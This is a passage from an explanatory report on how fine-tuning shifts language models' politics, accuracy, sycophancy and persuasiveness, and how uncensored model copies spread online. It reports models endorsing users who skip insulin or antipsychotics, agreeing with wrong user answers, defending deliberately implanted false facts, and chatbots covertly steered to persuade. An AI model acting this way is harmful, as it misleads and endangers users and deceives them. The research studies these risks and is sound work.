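Graham and colleagues then tried to provoke extreme views with 85 prompts on right-wing themes, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 on left-wing themes, such as revolutionary violence. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). Another 40 prompts came from imagined users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. Scores for these ranged from 0 (the model endorsed the belief) to 1 (the model fully pushed back).

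| Training data | Examples | Right-wing extremity | Left-wing extremity | Pushback on delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Right-leaning business finance | 62 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Right-coded taste in music | 100 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
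| Left-coded taste in music | 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Progressive workplace advice | 50 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Supplement marketing | 50 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Accurate food safety, wellness tone | 100 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Food pseudoscience | 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Training on the music data, where the answers favor country over hip-hop and never mention politics, produced the highest right-wing score. One of the economics models generated the pseudoscientific claim that genes explain most of the difference in IQ scores between Black and white people, while the original model's response rejected that claim. The left-leaning economics model generated an argument that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

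The fall in pushback may matter more in everyday use, because people do ask chatbots about their health. The wellness set gave accurate food-safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine, yet pushback fell from 0.74 to 0.58 after training on it. A model trained on supplement marketing endorsed a decision by a user with grandiose delusions to stop taking antipsychotic drugs. The model trained on pseudoscience told a user who was skipping insulin that the pancreas would remember its "true ancient function". The pseudoscience dataset was deliberately false, so it isn't an example of innocent data. Training on it also lowered the model's score on a maths test by 16 points, while every other model stayed within 1 point of the original.

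Surprisingly, pushback fell to 0.51 after training on business finance, lower than after the wellness prose, even though the finance data concerns matters such as portfolios and pricing. Training on right-leaning academic economics raised it to 0.82, so a right-leaning stance alone can't explain the drop. The finance answers are written in the style of a practising adviser, and a model that has learned to help clients carry out their plans might challenge them less, but nobody has tested this.

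### How strong is the evidence?

AI judges might share the biases of the models they score. Graham and colleagues had three other AI models rescore the economics results, and their scores for the shifts correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the first judge's. The shift also appeared in a test without a judge, in which the model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The original GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning economics training and 86% after left-leaning training.

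The evidence for an increase in extreme views is weaker. Many of the prompts are leading, and the judge is instructed to count a "both sides" treatment of bigotry as partly extreme. The right-leaning economics model scored slightly higher on the left-wing test than on the right-wing one. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a greater tendency to go along with any extreme premise.

Training on balanced economics data is the most useful check on this. In the first test, it raised right-wing extremity exactly as much as training on right-leaning economics data did. In a later run with five answers per prompt, the two differed. On the table's scale, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-leaning model 0.40. Balanced data therefore raised the score more than half as much as right-leaning data did.

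The Wahl-O-Mat, a German government questionnaire written by people, gives a better sense of scale. It matches voters to parties by their answers to 38 policy statements. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, at 86%. After right-leaning economics training, it still agreed most with the Greens, at 75%, so on plain policy questions it had become more moderate, not far-right. The model trained on right-coded music, however, agreed 89% with Alternative for Germany, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

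The results for Gemma-3 are smaller and less clear. The average shift was −0.04 after right-leaning economics but −0.06 after balanced economics, so the judge's scores aren't evidence that the right-leaning content caused the first shift. In the two-answer test, however, Gemma's share of left-leaning choices fell further after right-leaning training (from 39% to 21%) than after balanced training (to 32%). The leftward shift of 0.09 after left-leaning training is easier to interpret, because balanced training moved the model the other way.

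Companies rarely train on one narrow subject alone, and adding other data weakens the effect. When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of general questions, the average leftward shift fell from +0.20 to +0.10. The rightward shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained statistically significant on only two of the ten subjects.

Text written by people can also produce a shift. Training on question-and-answer pages from conservative and libertarian think tanks moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07, and training on pages from progressive ones moved it by +0.11. The share of highly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the conservative and libertarian pages and to 5.1% with the progressive ones. Because these pages discuss policy openly, they are a weaker test of whether harmless-looking data can spread a slant.

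The food-safety results are better evidence of a change in style than of a change in belief. Wellness-toned training raised the judge's credulity score by 0.27 even on the control questions about hobbies and games. The judge is instructed to score how an answer relates to evidence, not whether it is correct, so a model that writes about everything like a wellness magazine will get a high credulity score.

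Simple word associations may explain another part of the effect. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose options like "right" and "starboard" 54% of the time when asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose them 47% of the time, and a left-trained model 42%. Graham and colleagues suspect that the political shift comes from a persona, as in emergent misalignment, but they did not test for one inside the model.

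There is good evidence that a narrow, slanted dataset can shift GPT-4.1 on many other subjects, in a mostly predictable direction. How often this happens in real products is unknown. The workplace advice suggests that it could happen, since 50 examples shifted the model about 90% as far to the left as 200 left-leaning economics answers did. But a developer who read that advice would probably notice the slant, because it takes clear positions on office attendance, pronouns and diversity.

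### Adapting a model to a language

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested whether a model adapted for one side of a conflict favours that side. It used Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models built from it: Lapa and MamayLM, which are for Ukrainian users, and Saiga, which is for Russian users. The test covered ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine, such as the claim that Ukraine's government is a Nazi regime. Each model had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian narrative.

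With detailed analytical prompts in Russian, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for the original Gemma, 78% for Saiga and 77.5% for MamayLM. On the "Nazi regime" claim, Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed much the same facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as a legitimate side in a historical debate.

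Lapa was weak in English and Ukrainian as well as Russian, scoring 9.5 points below the four-model average in English and 12 points below it in Ukrainian. The models differed less on better-documented events. In Russian, all four gave 75% to the factual position on the annexation of Crimea, and Lapa stayed at 60% or above on the killings in Bucha in every condition.

These percentages are an unreliable measure of what a model would tell a user. In one Russian answer, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, then gave that position 35%. With a more conversational prompt, it gave 75%. The same change of prompt moved MamayLM in Russian from well above the four-model average to slightly below it. The study's ten claims and one base model are too few to establish that Ukrainian adaptation weakens resistance to Russian narratives, and MamayLM is a counterexample.

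The study does show that a model's intended audience is a poor guide to its stance. This is compatible with Graham and colleagues' results, because their datasets repeat one outlook in nearly every answer, while text used to teach a model a language may contain little political argument. Kamińska and Klynina guess that Lapa's data was mostly literary, cultural and everyday text and that Saiga's included Russian-language rebuttals of propaganda, but they did not examine the training data.

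### Training a model to answer censored questions

Modifying a model can also widen the range of information it provides. R1 1776, Perplexity's 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, was meant to do this. Perplexity's staff worked with experts to identify about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The change was deliberate and concerned the subjects covered in training, unlike the accidental shifts in Graham and colleagues' experiments.

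Independent tests suggest that it worked, but not under all conditions. A developer who goes by xlr8harder asked several models to write text critical of the Chinese government, and TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that R1 1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) searched a 70-billion-parameter version for topics it would not discuss. The uncompressed version did well, but a compressed copy again refused requests in line with Communist Party positions. People who ask in Chinese or run a compressed copy at home may therefore benefit less than Perplexity's own tests suggest.

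## Does fine-tuning make a model less accurate or more persuasive?

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when nothing in the training data is false, and training on invented documents can make it treat a false claim as fact. The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. In the largest study so far, retraining models on successful arguments did not make them measurably more persuasive, but they did become more persuasive when a second model picked the best of their draft replies.

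### New facts and made-up answers

A model hallucinates when it makes up an answer and presents it as fact. Developers often fine-tune a model on facts that weren't in its pre-training data, such as details of a company's own products. Many researchers suspected that this encourages hallucination, because it trains the model to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by fine-tuning models to answer questions from memory and varying the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model.

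The models learned the new facts much more slowly than facts that matched what they already knew, and their hallucinations increased linearly with the number of new facts they learned. Because models learn the new facts last, stopping training early should limit the hallucinations, although it doesn't reliably preserve the model's refusals.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later research. The first is that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the way it was trained to respond to unfamiliar questions. If those training examples all had specific answers, the model will give a specific answer too. The second is that the model uses newly learned names in answers where they don't belong. A model that has just learned who runs one small company might give the same name when asked about another.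 Both explanations could be true. Training examples whose answer is "I don't know" should help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

Both explanations concern a model that answers from memory. The effect is probably smaller in a product that looks up its answers in documents, because it has less need to guess. The models from the 2024 experiment are also old now, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

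### Training a model to sound warm

Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy when the developer only wants to change a model's tone. Many companies train their chatbots to sound friendly and caring. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how this affects the factual accuracy of the answers.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and reassurance, while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They tested each model before and after training with 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

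All five models became less accurate. Across the five, wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong across tasks, and the relative increase was about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which must come from particular models and conditions, since the average for plain questions is lower.

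The gap grew when users revealed something about themselves. In one version of the test, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and proposing London. Both the original and the warm models made more mistakes in this case, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with the user sycophancy. When the user expressed sadness without suggesting an answer, the gap was 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

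The best evidence that warmth caused the errors is a comparison with "cold" training. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be terse and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing the original models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training them to be warm.

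A developer who tested only refusals and academic knowledge could easily miss the change. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all except the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept their scores on the academic test MMLU. GPT-4.1 pushed back less against delusions after training on wellness-toned prose, which may be a related effect.

The result is fairly convincing because it appeared in five models of very different sizes. Its practical importance is less clear, because nobody knows how often people express a mistaken belief or say they are sad when they ask a factual question. Large companies also use more elaborate training, some of which may teach a model to disagree kindly. But many smaller developers of companionship apps probably use simple fine-tuning similar to the experiment's.

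### Implanting a false fact

Fine-tuning a model on new facts or for a warm tone reduces its accuracy by accident, but someone can also deliberately fine-tune a model to accept a particular false claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a model merely repeats the claim or uses it like any other fact.

The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false claim as true. They repeated this for 24 claims, usually implanting one at a time, and sorted the claims by plausibility. The most plausible were invented or altered news events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Next came false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning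 down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were technical errors that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, contradicted basic knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted claim behaves like real knowledge. They measured it in three ways:

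- They gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. One version of the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and its tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- They challenged the claim. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue against it for four turns.
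- They examined the model's internal activity with probes, to see whether the claim looked more like a true statement or a false one.

Except for the most absurd claims, the implanted facts scored well on all three measures. The models applied them in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from the claim. Telling a model to ignore its recent training and rely on common sense made only a slight difference. In debates, the models often tried to persuade their opponents and cited supporting details from the invented documents. In a separate test on six claims, Qwen3 32B mostly kept its implanted beliefs even when it reasoned for longer.

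Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much less stable. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The model's internal activity still differed between such claims and true ones. Training seems to have taught the model to use the false law without fully replacing the real one.

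Other methods worked less well. A carefully written prompt could get a model to use a false claim in its tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Editing the weights to replace one fact with another did poorly on almost every test. Training on paraphrases of a single description also gave weaker results than training on varied documents. This may explain why Gekhman and colleagues, who taught facts through question-and-answer examples, found new facts so slow to learn. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim.

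The scores probably overstate the success somewhat. An AI judge decided whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers left out answers it classed as ambiguous. The results for recent events are also less impressive than they look, because the original model already treated many false versions as more plausible than what really happened.

Conceivable events are much easier to implant than absurd ones. This is the most worrying result for public information, because a false report about a company, a treaty or a politician is usually conceivable. A user who doubts the claim and questions the model may then get a detailed defence of it instead of a correction.

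### Can training make a model more persuasive?

A false or slanted answer is more likely to mislead people if it is persuasive. The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 participants in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

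Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a model that had instructions to argue for a particular position, and afterwards they rated the statements again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

persuasive effect = mean agreement after the conversation − mean agreement in the control group

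The calculation also adjusts for people's initial views. An effect of 8 points means that, on average, people ended up 8 points closer to the model's position than they otherwise would have.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Both versions had already gone through ordinary chat training on 100,000 conversations. The first method was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the earlier experiment, so that the model would copy what had worked. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score.

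Each method could be on or off, which gave four versions of each Llama model. Their persuasive effects in points were:

| Model | Chat training only | With supervised fine-tuning | With reply selection | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across both models, supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, while reply selection added 2.32 points. Reply selection raised the small model's effect by 51%, bringing it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model that scored about 8.6.

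This gain came from using a fine-tuned reward model to choose among replies, which did not change the weights of the model that wrote them. Hackenburg does not make this distinction in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), where he says that small models can be "fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". With fine-tuning but no reward model, the small model scored only 6.7 points.

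That also limits what the experiment shows about people with few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such people could use these techniques to build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B runs on a laptop, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could refuse to train or run such a model. Someone could train an open-weight model to do the scoring instead, but would still need thousands of conversations with opinion ratings taken before and after each one. Preference training on the chosen replies might also build the gain into Llama's weights. Both seem feasible, but the experiment did not test either.

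It is unclear why supervised fine-tuning did so little. Many of the "most persuasive" conversations may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so copying the model's side of them would teach little. Changing a model's weights may still make it more persuasive in other cases. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size. OpenAI's own post-training therefore seems to have made a large difference, though outsiders can't see what the company changed.

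Prompting also made models more persuasive. Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. This is as much as reply selection added to the Llama models, and it requires no training. A tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4. Reply selection did less for commercial models, adding an average of 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

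### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. About four in five claims scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). The sample came only from conversations with GPT-4o, so its ratings of other models' claims are less certain.

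Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of Llama | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reply selection for Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reply selection for commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
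| Telling Llama 405B to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

In the first row, fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations made it more accurate, so persuasion training doesn't always reduce accuracy. Reply selection reduced Llama's accuracy only slightly, and any reduction in the commercial models was too small to detect. The largest drop in accuracy came from an update to a commercial product that OpenAI presumably did not design to win political arguments.

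Much of the pattern seems to come from the number of claims a model makes. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A model that has to produce evidence quickly may run out of facts it can state reliably and start making up claims, although the study didn't test this explanation.

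Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in persuasion. Reply selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points, but the replies the reward model chose contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation than ordinary replies. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for roughly 0.35 points of the gain. The rest must have come from other differences between the replies, perhaps how relevant the claims were or how well the reply answered the person's doubts.

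False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 405B to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that made more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy thus looks like a side effect of making many claims, so a developer could in principle reduce it without making the model much less persuasive.

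The side effect can still be large. The researchers used a statistical model to find the combinations of model, instructions and training that should be most persuasive. The actual conversations that used these combinations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

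People may not be good at filtering out an AI's false claims. In an experiment for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered factual questions and then talked briefly with an AI assistant that argued for a true or a false answer. On questions where they were initially unsure, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but only 47% of their new answers were correct, no better than the 50% before. The assistant was at least as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones.

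### How well do these effects hold up in ordinary use?

The persuasion experiments measure what happens after a person has agreed to a political conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and assigned them an issue. People could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so they seem to have been interested. The sample wasn't representative of the UK population, though adjusting for age, sex and education barely changed the main results.

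The effects also faded. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The effect of written messages faded less. A 200-word text by the same model had an immediate effect of 6.1 points, compared with 8.8 for a conversation, but a month later the effects were 3.0 and 3.2 points. Someone who wants a lasting change may therefore gain little by using a chatbot that argues back instead of a written message, which is much easier to distribute.

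Another limit is that participants only reported their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) addresses this with further large experiments that also measured behaviour, and it reports sizeable effects on political actions. The finding that AI conversations persuade people has also held up in tougher comparisons. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers compared an AI that relied on facts and evidence with human persuaders who earned bonuses for success. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2. The AI shifted them by almost 13 points, which was 8.2 more than ordinary people and 5.6 more than the tournament winners.

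The most serious challenge comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

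Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects amount to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The smaller effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters to create more openings. The arguments also had little effect when they did appear, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received at least one. Hidden arguments were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and a passing remark is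 probably less convincing than a sustained argument.

This experiment changed the chatbot's instructions but not its weights, so it isn't a direct test of fine-tuning. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that training for persuasion could make a model more effective, but training can't make people bring up the subject. In a rough calculation, if training increased the hidden effect by 51%, the largest gain that reply selection produced for Llama, the effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.051 standard deviations, which is still only a seventh of the effect of one open conversation.

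A company could get around this by raising the subject more often or arguing harder, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instructions, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A general political slant would be harder to avoid, because it could affect answers on many subjects without the chatbot steering the conversation towards any of them. Velez and colleagues expect that outside auditors would find such a slant easier to detect, since it would show up in so many answers. Their experiment didn't test how persuasive such a slant would be.

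## How do modified models spread?

Several people usually work on a modified model before it reaches most of its users. One person removes the refusals and uploads the result, another compresses it to run on a home computer, and a third builds it into a chatbot or other application. Each step leaves more copies online, and the people involved often have no contact with each other. Models also keep some traits of the models they came from, so users can get a model with a political slant or hidden behaviour that its last developer knew nothing about.

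### From one upload to many copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed account of this chain. The researchers searched Hugging Face with dozens of keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories they found (a repository is the page and files for one upload). They counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies from January 2024 to early March 2026, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

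One developer's models were copied far more than average. The developer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies by other people, more than nine each, while everyone else's models averaged about 1.9.

Originals and copies mostly come from different accounts. At least 1,055 accounts published originals. Most of them (61%) published only one, and only 24% also published copies. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of all copies. The largest published 2,905 and takes requests from the public. Another account published 364, but it had converted more than 26,000 models in total, so it doesn't seem to seek out uncensored ones.

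Uncensored models mostly stay uncensored when they are compressed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that compressed copies answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the uncensored models they came from.

Automation has made the first step much faster. Developers published about 89 new originals a month before automated tools appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs links a little over half of the newer models to automation. The remaining models, roughly 150 a month, came from other or unknown methods and still exceed the earlier monthly total, so automation may not explain the whole increase.

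### Why removing an upload leaves the copies

A compressed copy is a complete model in someone else's account, so it stays online and still works if Hugging Face removes the original. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms, which Hugging Face doesn't control. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also upload it again.

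Three accounts publish half of the copies, so acting against them would affect many more models than acting against individual makers. It would also affect harmless work, because some of these accounts convert ordinary models too.

One of the three is no longer on Hugging Face. Its profile is gone, along with its models, which included 936 compressed copies of uncensored models. 10a Labs says these copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many. The study therefore gives good reason to expect takedowns of originals to fail, but it doesn't measure how much harder the models are to find after a major copier disappears.

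### From copies to applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main website for sharing software code, and found 1,643 application projects that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

This growth began in mid-2025, several months before automation increased the supply of models. It coincided with improvements in Ollama, a program that can download and run a model with a single command. In their instructions, 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, which Ollama offers by default, is used in 30% of the projects. Developers who can easily install one suitable model have little use for thousands of others.

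The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth. AI coding assistants also improved in 2025, which may have led to more new projects of every kind. But the growth began before the supply of models increased, so the larger supply can't have started it.

Companies spread modified models through the same channels as hobbyists. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model by the French company Mistral. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub projects use either Venice.ai's service or the uncensored model.

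The study classes 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they are designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classes the rest as ambiguous and has no category for harmless applications, so it can't show how many of the remaining 75% are a problem.

Few of the applications seem to concern news or politics. The largest groups are general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document processing (16%), and the smaller ones include erotic role-play and coding. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 52 web applications, most of which offered erotic role-play. The uncensored models in their tests can produce political material: they answered 81% of prompts about political campaigning, compared with 22% for ordinary models. These application counts offer little evidence that people use the models this way,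 although a general chatbot could write propaganda without its project page mentioning politics.

### How large is the supply, and how much of it do people use?

The totals are approximate. GPT-5 sorted the repositories once, and 10a Labs did not check a sample against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The totals also count repositories rather than distinct models. Several repositories may contain the same weights in different formats, and two makers may upload nearly identical versions of one popular model.

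Other counts are similar in size but use different definitions. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories in September 2025, using a keyword list that included "roleplay". Lin and colleagues found 11,598 by tracing models back to the models and datasets they came from, and about 75% of these were compressed copies. Their wider definition includes base models that never had safeguards, and their list contains R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to answer politically censored questions. NPR reported in 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

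Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). The 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs identified, which include merges and some harmful datasets, would be only about 0.5% of that total.

The uncensored share of derivatives (models built on other models) is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. Sokhansanj counted 1,525 uncensored versions of the second and third generations of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) cites a press figure of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives, which would put the uncensored share at about 1.5%. But when Ito and Takaguchi searched Hugging Face, they found only 5,125 fine-tuned versions listed under Alibaba's official models.

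Download figures also suggest a modest scale. The repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model at the time. By May 2026, the most popular small Qwen model had reached 206.8 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million overall. However, ten models account for 85 million of these, and several of the ten are ordinary base models that nobody had uncensored.

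The number of copies is also a poor guide to their reach. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj recorded. More than half of the repositories used a format designed for home computers, but uncompressed models were downloaded the most.

Download counts can include repeat downloads, and they miss people who use a model through a website, which can serve thousands of users from one download. Lin and colleagues mention an uncensored chat service that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. Most use on private computers leaves no public record.

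SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan that found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running local AI models, mostly the same few models in identical formats. About 23,000 of the computers produced most of the activity. The scan is good evidence that people run models outside the large companies' services, but it covers local models in general, so it can't be used to estimate how many people run uncensored ones.

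### What derivatives inherit

A derivative keeps whatever fine-tuning doesn't change, so a flaw in one popular model can reach many others, as Chinese officials have warned. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models, gives the example of an IBM model with 146 derivatives. It also found that models in the same family resemble each other significantly, but this doesn't establish which traits will survive a particular round of training.

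Political censorship is a useful test because Chinese models often refuse questions that other models answer. Ito and Takaguchi put 300 politically sensitive questions, in Chinese, to 17 Chinese models, four Japanese derivatives of Qwen and four versions of Meta's Llama. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". The Chinese models refused or expressed reservations 40.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the Japanese derivatives and 5.8% for the Llama models.

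Of the four derivatives, two never refused, one refused 11% of the questions and one refused 35.7%. All four had received further training on Japanese text, so this training alone can't explain the difference. The 11% result is weak evidence of inherited censorship, because one Llama model refused 21.3% of the same questions. Some of the questions were requests for help with manipulation or false information, which ordinary safety training can also teach a model to refuse.

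The derivative with the 11% rate called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution. The one with the 35.7% rate called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A search for refusal phrases can miss answers like these, so it may underestimate how much of the original slant remains.

In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for slanted answers as well as refusals. They tested a model that the Japanese company Abeja built on Qwen2.5. When they asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations together with the Chinese government's denials. In one answer, it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud. Its answer about a disputed group of islands changed when the question included the Chinese name as well as the Japanese one.

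The researchers found something similar in NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about Taiwan's history as "its own country", but gave the official Chinese position when "its" had a misplaced apostrophe. Such examples show that a slant can survive adaptation and appear only with certain wording. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked each question only about three times. Some of the same answers could also come from propaganda in web training data rather than being inherited from the base model.

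Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its slant. Colville and colleagues report that uncensored versions of DeepSeek still gave answers shaped by Chinese information policy. A model can therefore answer every question and still omit or play down information that the original developer's government wants to hide.

### Learning from another model's answers

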